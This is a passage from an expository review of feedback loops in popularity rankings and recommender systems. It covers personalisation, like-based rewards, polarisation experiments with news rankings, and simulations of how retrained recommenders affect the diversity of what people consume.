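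A second set of runs had 20 users, three channels of quality 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and quality weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The smaller the weight, the longer each channel stayed dominant. At a weight of 0.1, the second channel was most often close to dominant, followed by the first. Ravazzi and colleagues describe this as popularity favouring quality, but that doesn't fit, because the third channel has the highest quality and the first the lowest. At a weight of 0.001, their runs of 15,000 steps would contain only about ten changes of dominance by the estimate above, so the average of a single run is a poor guide to the stationary distribution.

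Rankings that count only recent clicks behave in the same way. Suppose two items are equally appealing, the upper one gets 60% of the clicks, and the site counts only the last W clicks. The items tie about once in 1,000 clicks when W = 100, but about once in 300 billion when W = 1,000. The effect of the starting state eventually disappears in both cases, but at W = 1,000 this would take too long for anyone to observe.

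Ravazzi and colleagues also analysed real data from 47 French news channels on YouTube, covering the publication history of 316,908 videos. They kept the 21 channels that published most steadily between June 2020 and July 2023 and computed each channel's weekly share of the views. The weekly shares were irregular, but their running averages levelled off for most channels, including France Inter, Brut and BFMTV. The averages for *Le Parisien* and *Le HuffPost* kept rising or falling.

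Flat running averages are weak evidence for a single stationary distribution. A running average almost always flattens, because after 100 weeks a new week can move it by at most one percentage point. More importantly, a market that had locked in by chance to one of several possible distributions would produce the same flat lines. Distinguishing these cases requires several histories of the same market, as in Music Lab, and YouTube has only one. The data show that popularity fluctuates considerably from week to week around fairly stable levels, which a model without randomness would not reproduce.

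### Settling time and the degree of personalisation

No published study seems to vary the degree of personalisation in a click ranking and measure how long the ranking takes to settle. We can still apply the rule of thumb to the earlier example, in which two equal groups have opposed tastes and 60% of users look at the second place. At λ = 0.5, when each group has its own favourite on top, a pair of users (one from each group) adds 0.24 on average to the lead in each list, with variance 0.43. The rule therefore gives 0.43/0.24², or about 7.5 pairs (15 users).

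| λ | Users until the lead outgrows chance, separate orders | The same, common order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 540 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 870 |
| 0.75 | 6 | cannot last |
| 1 | 3 | cannot last |

Click distributions settle slowly when λ is near the point where an arrangement stops being stable. That point is λ = 0 for separate orders and λ = 2/3 for a common order. Just above 2/3, a common order eventually disappears, but slowly. At λ = 0.7, if the other group's favourite leads a list by ten clicks, that lead takes about 1,250 users to disappear, so a short trial could easily record it as the final state.

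The nearest published work is a model of opinions, *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano, 2020). Each person holds one of two opinions. At each update, a person follows a personal source with probability s and otherwise copies someone else at random. The personal source tends to suggest the opinion that person has held most often. The model has no ranked list, and the two opinions do not differ in quality.

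At s = 0, everyone eventually agrees, after a number of updates per person that is of the order of the population. With a little personalisation they agree sooner, because the personal sources turn an early chance majority into a steady pull. With more, some runs never reach agreement, and at high values none do. When the personal source responds strongly to past opinions, people split into two camps after about 1/s² updates each, and agreement becomes unlikely above a certain population:

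| s | Updates per person until camps form | Population above which agreement usually fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 670 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |

Personalisation thus first shortens the time to agreement and then rules agreement out, while the time until camps form falls steadily.

*Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022) extends the model to many opinions. Without personalisation, 10,000 people who start with 10,000 different opinions hold only about 1,000 different opinions after nine updates each, and eventually just one. The level of personalisation that prevents agreement is about 0.05 in this case, and it shrinks towards zero as the population grows. A simulation with a few hundred users can therefore end in agreement at a level of personalisation that would keep millions of people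 divided.

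## An experiment in which people's clicks reorder the news

Formulas and simulated users can show the effect of λ only if people behave as the model assumes. D'Ignazi and colleagues also tested λ with people, whose clicks reordered lists of news articles during the experiment. They first measured how often people clicked and liked articles shown in random order, then used those rates in a simulation, and finally ran live rankings to check the simulation.

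### The model

A list has ten articles from different outlets about the same event, two for each of five stances: extreme left (−2), moderate left (−1), centre (0), moderate right (1) and extreme right (2). Users have stances on the same scale. Each user clicks one article, following the exponential position bias described earlier, and may then like or share it.

The left-leaning, centre and right-leaning groups of users each have their own list, and λ sets how much a click counts in the other two groups' lists. If the user also likes or shares the article, the click counts 1 + η times as much in all three lists.

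D'Ignazi and colleagues mostly compare η = 0 with η = 100. Suppose users like 40 of every 100 articles they click. At η = 100, those 40 clicks add 4,040 points and the other 60 clicks add only 60, so the list is effectively ranked by likes and shares.

Audience extremism is the average distance of the clicked articles from the centre, in either direction. Audience polarisation is, as before, the gap in average stance between the articles that right-leaning and left-leaning users click. If everyone clicked the five kinds of article equally often, extremism would be 1.2 and polarisation 0. If left-leaning users clicked only extreme-left articles and right-leaning users only extreme-right ones, polarisation would reach its maximum of 4.

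### What people click and like

D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 US residents on Prolific for the random-order experiment in May and June 2025, with quotas for gender and party. Each participant did four tasks, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. In each task they gave their own stance on the topic, picked an article from a list of titles labelled left, centre or right, and read it. They then said whether they would like or share it on social media. This gave about 1,700 clicks.

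Ranking position had the mild effect reported earlier (β = 1.09), and users preferred articles that matched their own stance. Centre users gave about 40% of their clicks to centre articles, and users at either extreme gave about 30% to articles of their own stance, compared with the 20% each kind of article would get if stance made no difference. Moderates also preferred their own kind, but less strongly.

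Extreme-left users said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they clicked and extreme-right users about 47%, compared with 30–40% for moderate and centre users. This pattern held only partly for gender policies, because right-leaning users were less active on that topic.

Each article's stance was based on the political leaning that the website Ground News gives its outlet, not on the article's text. Participants couldn't see whether a title came from a moderate or an extreme outlet, and after reading they often judged an extreme article to be moderate. When D'Ignazi and colleagues used the participants' judgements instead of the ratings, the preference for like-minded articles looked stronger. That may be partly because people tend to see an article they have chosen as close to their own view.

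### Why both settings push the centre down

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows what η and λ each do. The list has one left article (−2), one centre article (0) and one right article (2), and there are two equally large groups of users, left and right. If the order had no effect, users would give 50% of their clicks to their own side's article, 40% to the centre article and 10% to the other side's. They like half of the own-side articles they click, a fifth of the centre ones and none from the other side. β is 1.09.

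In a shared list ranked only by clicks, the centre article goes to the top because it appeals to 40% of everyone. Each side's article appeals to 50% of one group and 10% of the other, or 30% on average. With separate lists, each group's own article goes to the top because it appeals to 50% of that group, while the centre article appeals to 40%.

Rewarding likes has a different effect on the shared list. At η = 100, a click on the centre article adds 21 points on average, and a click on an article from the user's own side adds 51. Ignoring the effect of position, the centre article gains 8.4 points per user and each side's article gains 12.8, so the centre article falls to the bottom.

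| λ | η | Final order | Extremism | Polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Centre, then the two sides | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 100 | The two sides, then centre | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0 | Own side, centre, other side | 1.23 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 100 | Own side, centre, other side | 1.23 | 1.75 |

Taste alone would give 1.20 and 1.60, so a shared ranking by clicks makes consumption more moderate than taste does. The reward adds most to extremism because it lifts both sides' articles for everyone. Separate lists add most to polarisation because they lift only the like-minded article. In the last row the reward changes nothing, because the own-side article is already first. If each side had moderate and extreme articles, the reward could also affect which of them comes first.

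### The simulations

D'Ignazi and colleagues put the rates from the random-order experiment into the simulations described earlier. Polarisation and extremism both rose with λ and with η, even when the increases were small. The averages levelled off after about 200 to 300 users. Full personalisation combined with a large reward gave the highest values in all four topics.

Immigration and climate change started with the highest extremism and polarisation and reacted less to the reward. Gender policies and vaccination started lower and reacted strongly to both settings, vaccination most of all.

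In their discussion, D'Ignazi and colleagues attribute polarisation mainly to personalisation and extremism to the reward. Their simulations support only the first claim. Personalisation without a reward produced about as much extremism as the reward without personalisation for gender policies and vaccination, and more for immigration and climate change.

The model builds on the theory in *Ranking for engagement*, which doesn't predict this effect of λ on extremism. Germano and colleagues assume that users want to know some quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and that users' prior views and the articles both scatter around the true value in a bell curve. They define "misinformation" as the average distance between the clicked articles and the truth, which equals extremism if the truth lies at the centre. By their Proposition 4, more personalisation raises engagement and polarisation,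 but they find that it leaves misinformation roughly unchanged.

The theory and the experiment give different results because users see different information before they click. In the theory, users know only which side an article is on, so personalisation replaces a click on an article at +1.5 with a click on one at about −1.5, and the distance from the centre stays the same. In the experiment, centre articles have their own label and draw clicks from everyone. This gives them an advantage in a shared list. Separate lists remove that advantage, and extremism rises.

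The theory and the simulations give the same result for η, but that result depends on which users like articles. Germano and colleagues assume that users like only articles close to their own view, and that users far from the centre are more likely to like anything. In the simplest version of their formula, the probability of being an active user is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation from it and 86% at two. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6.

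When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to be active, the same change reduced polarisation to 1.3 and misinformation to 1.7. Most users in a bell curve are near the truth, so their likes push accurate articles up. They expect this case to apply to entertainment, sport and other topics where people with strong political views don't share more than others.

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured a much shallower U-shape than the one in the theory, since centre users liked 30–40% of what they clicked, rather than almost none. The reward still raised extremism in their simulations. One likely reason is that their participants' stances were concentrated towards the extremes instead of following a bell curve.

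Germano and colleagues show that rewarding likes can reduce misinformation if the truth lies far to the left or right. So a rise in audience extremism doesn't by itself mean that people read less accurate articles.

For political news, Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each like or share. A platform that wants as much activity as possible chooses a very high η, and the tax makes a lower η more profitable. The platform could instead respond by personalising more, which also increases activity, so they suggest that regulators may have to look at both settings.

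### Live rankings

For the live experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 1,534 new participants and set up 24 rankings that evolved separately. Each of the four topics had three rankings with λ = 0 and η = 0, and three with λ = 1 and η = 100. Every ranking started in random order. The site gave each participant one ranking per topic, locked it while the participant clicked and responded, and then updated it for the next person. Each ranking received about 253 clicks, and the analysis used the last 200.

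Extremism was higher with personalisation and the reward in all four topics, though the difference for climate change was not statistically significant. Polarisation was higher in every topic except gender policies. Extremism increased most for vaccination, and polarisation increased most for vaccination and climate change.

Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than under the shared ranking. An increase of that size would, for example, raise such articles from 25 to about 30 of every 100 clicks. Clicks on centre articles fell by 15–20%. Centre users' clicks did not change significantly.

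The articles' average positions in the ranking show where this came from. Each stance has two articles, so its average position can range from 1.5 (best) to 9.5 (worst).

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left-leaning users' own | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
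| Centre users' own | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right-leaning users' own | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

As in the three-article example, centre articles led the shared list. That list also favoured the left, probably because the participants leaned slightly left, so right-leaning users saw their own side's articles at the bottom. Separate lists therefore made a bigger difference to them. Extreme-right articles moved up 4.5 places on average in the right-leaning list, and extreme-left articles moved up 1.9 places in the left-leaning list. Even with a reward of 100, the left-leaning lists had moderate-left articles first, and centre articles slightly ahead of extreme-left ones.

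With β at 1.09, an article that climbs 4.5 places is about 1.5 times as likely to be clicked as one that stays put, and an article that climbs 1.9 places is about 1.2 times as likely. One would expect a larger shift among right-leaning users than among left-leaning ones from the ranks alone, but the reported rise is about 20% for both. Average places are too coarse to explain this discrepancy.

The simulation correctly predicted which topics would be the most extreme and polarised, and how the two settings would compare. This is good evidence that people click in much the same way when the order responds to their clicks as when it is random. It is weaker evidence about other contexts, because the simulation took its rates from people recruited the same way, using the same interface and reading about the same topics.

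We can't tell from the experiment how much of the change is due to personalisation, because λ and η changed together. D'Ignazi and colleagues recommend running all four combinations in future. Until someone does, only the simulations support the claim that personalisation matters more for polarisation.

The significance tests also look stronger than they are. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared individual clicks, about 600 per topic and setting, but clicks in the same ranking are not independent, because everyone saw an order that earlier participants had produced. Each setting had only three histories per topic. If personalisation had no effect, the three personalised histories would still be the most polarised of the six once in 20 times, so a one-tailed test on whole rankings could not get below p = 0.05 for a single topic. The agreement across topics is more persuasive than any single p-value.

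The lists may not have settled, especially with full personalisation, where each ranking's 253 clicks are split among three lists. Participants also had to click exactly one article, so they could not scroll past the news altogether, and their likes recorded what they said they would do. Pilot versions with other layouts and labels gave similar patterns in the random-order experiment.

### When the likes are visible

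The lists in these experiments didn't show how popular an article was, so popularity could only affect choices through position. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, tested the effect of also showing popularity counts. In March 2026, 166 participants chose from lists without counts, and in September, 204 others saw likes and shares next to each article. The four topics were the same as before. The order and the counts were random and independent of each other, so their effects can be separated.

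Articles in the top place got 17.8% of the clicks and those at the bottom got 7.8%. The ratio between them is 2.3, or a factor of about 1.10 per place, close to the earlier estimate of 1.09. Articles with the highest like counts got 21% of the clicks and those with the lowest got 7.2%. Like counts alone predicted clicks better than position alone or stance alone, and the model with all three predicted best.

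In the model, the chance of a click is proportional to the number of likes raised to a power γ, which works like α in the search engine model of Germano and Sobbrio. The counts ran from a few likes to about 1,000, so a ratio of 2.9 between the chances of a click at the highest and lowest counts implies a γ of very roughly 0.2. That is far below 1, the value above which small leads grow until one item gets all the clicks.

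Visible counts should therefore widen the gaps that position creates without changing their nature. If ten equally appealing articles are sorted by likes and every reader is equally likely to like them, the top one would get about 2.6 times as many clicks as the bottom one if people see the counts and about 2.2 times as many if they don't. This calculation is rough, because *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* had no feedback loop and the researchers exaggerated the differences between the counts to make them easier to notice. The people who saw counts and those who didn't also took part six months apart, so the study shows the effect of a higher count, not the effect of showing counts at all.

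### From clicks to opinions

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked but not whether their opinions changed. Germano and colleagues looked for changes of opinion after January 2018, when Facebook began giving more weight to comments, reactions and reshares, which amounts to raising η. They compared how the views of exposed and less exposed people changed between surveys before and after the update.

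In Italy, with 26,558 interviews, people who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely than others to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from an average of 36%. In the United States, with 11,234 survey responses, the corresponding estimates for Facebook users compared with users of other social media were 4 to 7 points, from an average of 19%.

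Affective polarisation, the gap between people's sympathy for their own party and for others, also rose in the Italian data. Germano and colleagues put the rise at around 0.9 of a standard deviation. This looks like a slip, because their estimate of 0.067 is only about 0.12 of the standard deviation of 0.57.

These comparisons can't rule out that something else affected internet users in the same months. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and Italy was in an election campaign early in 2018, though the results hold without those months. Like the live experiment, the update also changed both settings at once. It changed personalisation by giving reactions from people who weren't friends a multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5. This would correspond to a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 in the λ rule, though between circles of friends rather than political groups.

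Randomised trials have had mixed results. Trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election changed what people saw but had little effect on their attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that these three-month trials were too short, and that changing the feeds of only a small share of users misses how users' clicks affect one another's feeds.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports a seven-week trial with nearly 5,000 people in 2023. Users who moved from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, but moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US election.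 The alternatives improved some outcomes, but the trial found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

In a smaller online experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, people rated short argumentative posts on political topics. Simple changes to the rule for selecting posts affected the beliefs people formed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the study ("SoMe" means social media). A direct test of the loop would repeat the 24 live rankings and ask participants for their opinions before and after.

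## Recommenders retrained on the choices they caused

In the live news rankings, each list belonged to a fixed group of users. Many shops and streaming services instead build a separate list for each person with a recommender, a program that uses everyone's past choices to estimate what that person would like. They regularly retrain the recommender on new choices, many of which it prompted.

### Collaborative filtering

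Collaborative filtering recommends to each user what similar users chose. In its simplest form, the recommender finds the people whose histories are closest to that user's and recommends the item most popular among them. This is a popularity ranking within a group, but each user has a different group, and the groups change as the histories change.

Suppose a music site has four listeners and matches each one with the most similar other listener. It then recommends a song that the match has played and the listener hasn't.

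| | Songs played before | Recommended | Songs played after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listener 1 | A, B | nothing new | A, B |
| Listener 2 | A, B | nothing new | A, B |
| Listener 3 | A, C | B | A, B, C |
| Listener 4 | B, D | A | A, B, D |

Listeners 1 and 2 are each other's closest match. Listener 3 shares A with both of them, so the site recommends B to listener 3. It recommends A to listener 4 for the same reason.

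If both follow the recommendation, the average number of different songs per listener rises from 2 to 2.5. But A and B now have four listeners each, while C and D still have one each, so the Gini coefficient over songs rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The listeners' choices also become more alike. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two people have both chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. Its average over all pairs of listeners rises from 0.39 to 0.69.

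C and D don't spread because the site would recommend C only to someone whose closest match is listener 3, and there is no such person. An item that few people have chosen appears in few histories, so the recommender has few ways to suggest it, however good it is.

Larger systems often compare users indirectly. In matrix factorisation, the recommender gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. It chooses them so that multiplying each of a user's numbers by the matching number for an item, then adding the products, roughly reproduces the record of who chose what. Users with similar records get similar numbers, and so similar recommendations.

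### Fleder and Hosanagar's two urns

The diversity paradox is the combination of wider individual choice and narrower total demand. The idea goes back to *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009), which begins with a model of one group of similar customers and two products, white and black.

The first urn represents taste. A fraction p of its balls are white, so without recommendations a customer buys white with probability p. The second urn is the sales record, which starts with one ball of each colour. The site recommends whichever colour has more balls in this urn and tosses a coin if they are tied. The customer accepts the recommendation with probability r and otherwise buys according to taste. Each purchase adds a ball of that colour to the second urn, so it can change the next recommendation.

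The probability that the next customer buys white is therefore:

- (1 − r)p + r if white is ahead
- (1 − r)p if black is ahead
- (1 − r)p + r/2 if they are level

At p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, these probabilities are 85%, 35% and 60%. Whichever colour is ahead sells more than half the time, so either lead can last for ever. White ends up with either 85% or 35% of sales.

The earlier formula gives white a probability of 1 − 0.15/0.85 = 82% of keeping a one-click lead for good, and black a probability of 1 − 0.35/0.65 = 46%. White also takes the lead from a tie 60% of the time, so it finishes ahead in 73% of histories.

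With two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance of either product's share from one half. Without recommendations it would be 0.20. With them it is 0.35 or 0.15, depending on the history, and averages 0.30 over many histories. As with Pólya's urn, the average share doesn't show this increase in concentration, because white's average share is 71%, almost the same as the 70% that taste alone would give.

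Recommendations can concentrate sales by reinforcing either taste or chance. If taste is strong relative to the recommender's influence, as at p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, white always ends up with most of the sales, and its share rises from 90% to 92.5%. The less popular product can end up with most of the sales only if (1 − r)p is below one half. At p = 0.7, this requires customers to accept more than 29% of recommendations.

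Sales can become more equal if the less popular product ends up outselling the other. At p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, white ends up with either 70% or 45% of sales, and a 45 to 55 split is more even than the original 60 to 40. But white ends up with 45% in only about 19% of histories, and the average Gini coefficient still rises from 0.10 to 0.17. Fleder and Hosanagar found that the average fell only for extreme values of p and r, which they attributed mostly to the two balls that start the sales record.

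The model covers only one group, though. In the earlier example with opposed tastes, two groups each concentrated on a different favourite, and the site's total stayed evenly split. Fleder and Hosanagar used simulations to find out what happens with many overlapping groups.

### Recommendations against bestseller lists

Their simulation places 50 customers and 50 products on a map, and customers prefer nearby products. Each customer knows only some of the products, mostly mainstream ones, and may choose to buy nothing. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and makes it more tempting for that one purchase. Customers shop for 200 rounds without recommendations and then for 200 rounds with them. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

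| What the site recommends | Gini coefficient of sales |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The most popular product among similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, but with sales among similar customers divided by total sales | 0.74 |
| The best-selling product overall | 0.81 |
| The five best-selling products overall | 0.85 |
| The median-selling product | 0.61 |
| The lowest-selling product | 0.45 |

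Both kinds of collaborative filter concentrated sales, although the one that penalises popular products lowered the Gini coefficient in 17% of runs. Only this second filter produced the paradox in purchases, raising the number of different products each customer bought from 1.67 to 1.83, while the basic filter lowered it to 1.47. With both filters, customers came to know more products, which may be why people feel that recommendations broaden their horizons.

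Fleder and Hosanagar point out that a recommender may increase diversity if it replaces a bestseller list. However, part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 comes from the number of products shown. When the site recommended only the best-selling product, sales were no more concentrated than under the basic collaborative filter. Many customers ignored the bestseller because it didn't suit them, whereas the filter recommended a local favourite that was closer to each customer's taste, and more of them bought it.

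The concentration also depends on recommendations being persuasive. When they only made customers aware of a product, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the other filter lowered it by 1.4%.

### Training once and training repeatedly

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, isolated the effect of retraining. They simulated 100 users who each chose one new item at every step. Choices depended on an item's appeal and its rank, and an item in tenth place had to be about 6.3 times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it. Four recommenders learned from the users' behaviour: a popularity list, matrix factorisation, a filter based on the items' attributes and one based on the users' friends. The study compared these with a random list and an ideal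 one based on the users' true preferences.

When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal list and then drifted back. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, this excess similarity kept growing without making users better off. The popularity list made randomly paired users the most alike, and the attribute filter the least. Users whose choices had moved closest to those of their nearest match also tended to lose the most from the recommendations.

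The result on benefits is weaker than it sounds, because the simulated users already knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender can give such users little new information, so it can hardly help them. The comparison between one round of training and many doesn't have this problem, since the users are the same in both cases.

### Two simulations based on real purchases

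*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) and *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by largely the same team, start from real histories of what users bought or played. On each simulated day, the users who were active that day in the data make the same number of choices again, but the simulation picks the items. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, a user takes an item from the recommender's list of 20, and otherwise chooses independently.

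| | Barlacchi and colleagues | *The Diversity Paradox revisited* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Amazon: 2,191 people, 1,561 product categories | Amazon: 1,021 people, 1,448 items; Last.fm, a music site: 366 people, 9,254 artists |
| Recommenders | Six personalised ones and a popularity list | Eight personalised ones |
| Adoption rates | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% | 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100% |
| Retraining | Monthly, on the latest four months | Monthly, on everything so far; after a year, on the first months and the latest twelve |
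| Length | 24 months | 24 months |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 5 |

Both studies measure individual diversity with a Gini coefficient over the items a person has chosen, so a lower value means the person's purchases are spread more evenly. A second Gini coefficient covers everyone's purchases together.

In the 2025 study, the more people followed the recommendations, the lower the individual Gini coefficient was after two years. It was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender. Diversity across the whole site fell for every personalised recommender except NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. It fell most, by 28%, with LightGCN, which spreads information through the network of users and items. Similarity between users rose by 110% with LightGCN but fell by 33% with NeuMF.

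People who bought little changed their habits least. The top tenth of buyers and the middle 80% accounted for almost all of the gain in individual diversity, probably because the recommenders had too little data on the bottom tenth to tell those buyers apart.

In the 2026 study, the individual Gini coefficient on Last.fm fell sharply as adoption rose, while demand across the site changed little and similarity rose by at most 15%. On Amazon, individual diversity changed only mildly, but demand became much more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient over all purchases rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of every other product, by up to 86% for electrical outlets.

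The individual Gini coefficient can fall without people discovering more. On Last.fm, SpectralCF brought almost no new listeners to artists but led people to spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew. Someone who buys only coffee has an individual Gini coefficient of 0, the same as someone who buys fifty different things once each, because the measure leaves out everything the person never bought. Fleder and Hosanagar's count of different products doesn't have this flaw.

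### Personalised in name only

Some recommenders in these studies build a list for each person but still show nearly everyone the same items. In the 2025 study, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so at full adoption it behaved like a shared bestseller list. People used to buying the same few things spread their purchases over those 20 categories, which made each person's consumption more varied but also more like everyone else's.

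The 2026 study has a similar case. In the accuracy tests before the simulation, SpectralCF's recommendations on Amazon covered 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items for 1,021 people. DCN-V2 and BPR had the next lowest coverage, at 4.1% and 7.5%, and the other five recommenders covered between 39% and 71%. The three with the lowest coverage also concentrated demand and homogenised users the most. With only eight recommenders this could be partly luck, but it suggests checking how many different items a site's lists contain before assuming that a personalised recommender will act differently from a popularity list.

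Only the 2025 study includes a non-personalised baseline, a list of the most popular categories, and it uses the list mainly to judge accuracy. For 54% of users, the top ten on that list contained something they went on to buy, against 67% for NeuMF. Barlacchi and colleagues describe NeuMF as 42% better than the popularity list on nDCG, a score that gives more credit to correct items near the top, but by the scores they list, 0.281 and 0.140, it was twice as good. The most accurate recommender also concentrated demand the least, so accuracy and diversity didn't conflict here. LightGCN, which was less accurate than NeuMF but more accurate than the popularity list, is the study's closest thing to a test of how a shared list affects diversity.

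A theoretical model may partly explain why the outcomes vary so much. *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) describes three possible long-run states under collaborative filtering: choices can stay disordered, everyone can converge, or users can polarise into groups that each focus on a single item. In a region between disorder and polarisation, recommendations are personalised without trapping users in a narrow set of choices. The model reproduces the behaviour of Last.fm users well.

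### More followers or more months

The two simulation studies seem to disagree. The first reports that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. The second reports that individual diversity erodes as the loop runs, and describes the apparent gain as illusory. They are comparing different things, as some invented numbers with the reported pattern show:

| Individual Gini coefficient | Early in the simulation | After 24 months |
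| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Everyone follows recommendations | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first study found that individual diversity rises with adoption (down a column), and the second found that it falls over time (along a row). The two don't conflict, because the second study found the same rise with adoption when it compared adoption rates at the end of the simulation.

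To learn what recommendations do, we should compare outcomes with and without them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* found that the individual Gini coefficient rose over time at every adoption rate, including zero, so the rise can't be blamed on the recommender. "Illusory" is too strong a word for a gain in individual diversity over no recommendations that persists after 24 months. The study does show that following recommendations doesn't stop individual diversity from declining.

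Part of the decline probably comes from the measure itself, because repeat purchases only show up once a shopper's history is long enough. Suppose half of a shopper's purchases are always coffee and the other half rotate through ten other products. Their Gini coefficient is 0 after two purchases (one coffee and one other product), 0.17 after four and 0.41 after twenty, even though their habits haven't changed. The simulations begin with several months of real purchases, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

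Similarity between users has the same problem. Two people who each pick 2 of 10 items at random have an average Jaccard index of 0.14, which rises to 0.35 if they each pick 5. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) criticises earlier studies on similar grounds, since a growing overlap between users can reflect wider individual consumption, and proposes measuring diversity within and between users separately. On Amazon, longer histories could account for some of the rise in similarity over the 24 months, but they can't explain why it rose more at higher adoption rates unless users also bought a wider range of items.

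There is reason to think that some narrowing over time is real. In the simulations in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019), users consumed increasingly similar items over time even without recommendations. Recommendations weakened this narrowing but made users more like each other. This matches the second study's results for Amazon quite well.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of categories in each new list, which avoids the problem of growing histories. The study ran four recommenders through 15 cycles of recommending, choosing and retraining, with about 4,900 simulated shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In most cases the lists covered fewer categories as the cycles went on. The exception was one recommender's lists of toys at the finest level of categories,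 which stayed more varied than at the start. Shoppers always chose from the list, so the simulation can't separate the effect of recommendations from narrowing that would have happened anyway.

Here too, how alike the lists became depended on the type of recommender. After the last cycle for office products, the average Jaccard index between two shoppers' lists ranged from 0.064 to 0.223 across recommenders. The two lowest values came from generative recommenders, which produce an item's code piece by piece instead of scoring every item in the catalogue. The recommender with the lowest value for office products had the highest value for toys.

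### What the simulated choices leave out

The results depend on what users do when they ignore the recommender. In both studies based on Amazon data, a user who chooses independently picks from a set of candidates, of which 40% are items currently popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own most frequent choices and 20% are items new to the user. Apart from random noise and a bonus for rare items, an item with s past purchases has the weight

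(1 + s)^(G/τ)

where G is the user's individual Gini coefficient and τ is how much the user likes to explore. This is nearly the same as the rule in Germano and Sobbrio's search engine, with G/τ in place of α. At G = 0.5 and τ = 1, an item with 99 past purchases is about three times as likely to be chosen as one with 9. At τ = 0.25 it is 100 times as likely.

The original formula also includes the user's average number of purchases per item, which cancels out because it is the same for every candidate. The weight doesn't measure how well an item suits the user, so personal taste enters only through the list of past favourites. There is therefore feedback even in a simulation with no adoption. Users already follow popularity, and as their purchases become more uneven, G rises and they follow popularity more closely. This may be another reason individual diversity falls even when nobody uses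 the recommender.

Barlacchi and colleagues note that their rule also omits other factors, including prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty. The desire for novelty can change the result. When Fleder and Hosanagar made customers strongly averse to repeating recent purchases, the filter that marks down popular products lowered the Gini coefficient of sales by 0.03 instead of raising it.

The adoption rate is also the same whether the recommendations are good or bad, so at 80% a user makes 80% of their purchases from the list even if nothing on it is suitable. But in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, customers mostly ignored products far from their taste, which limited the influence of a single bestseller. The newer studies probably overstate how much a crude recommender like SpectralCF would concentrate demand on a real site, because some users would stop following its recommendations.

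High adoption rates can be realistic. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Netflix viewing that starts from a recommendation at about 80%. People would have found some of those titles anyway, so this figure is an upper limit on how much the recommender determines what they watch. Field trials are a better guide to the recommender's effect on diversity.

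Yang and colleagues replaced the formula with a language model. Given a written profile of each shopper, based on real purchases, the model picks one of five recommended products and gives a reason. This lets a choice depend on what the product is, though the model may not choose as the real shopper would. Every five cycles, the model also rewrites the profile based on the simulated shopper's choices, so the shopper's tastes can change along with the recommendations.

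## When recommendations also change what users like

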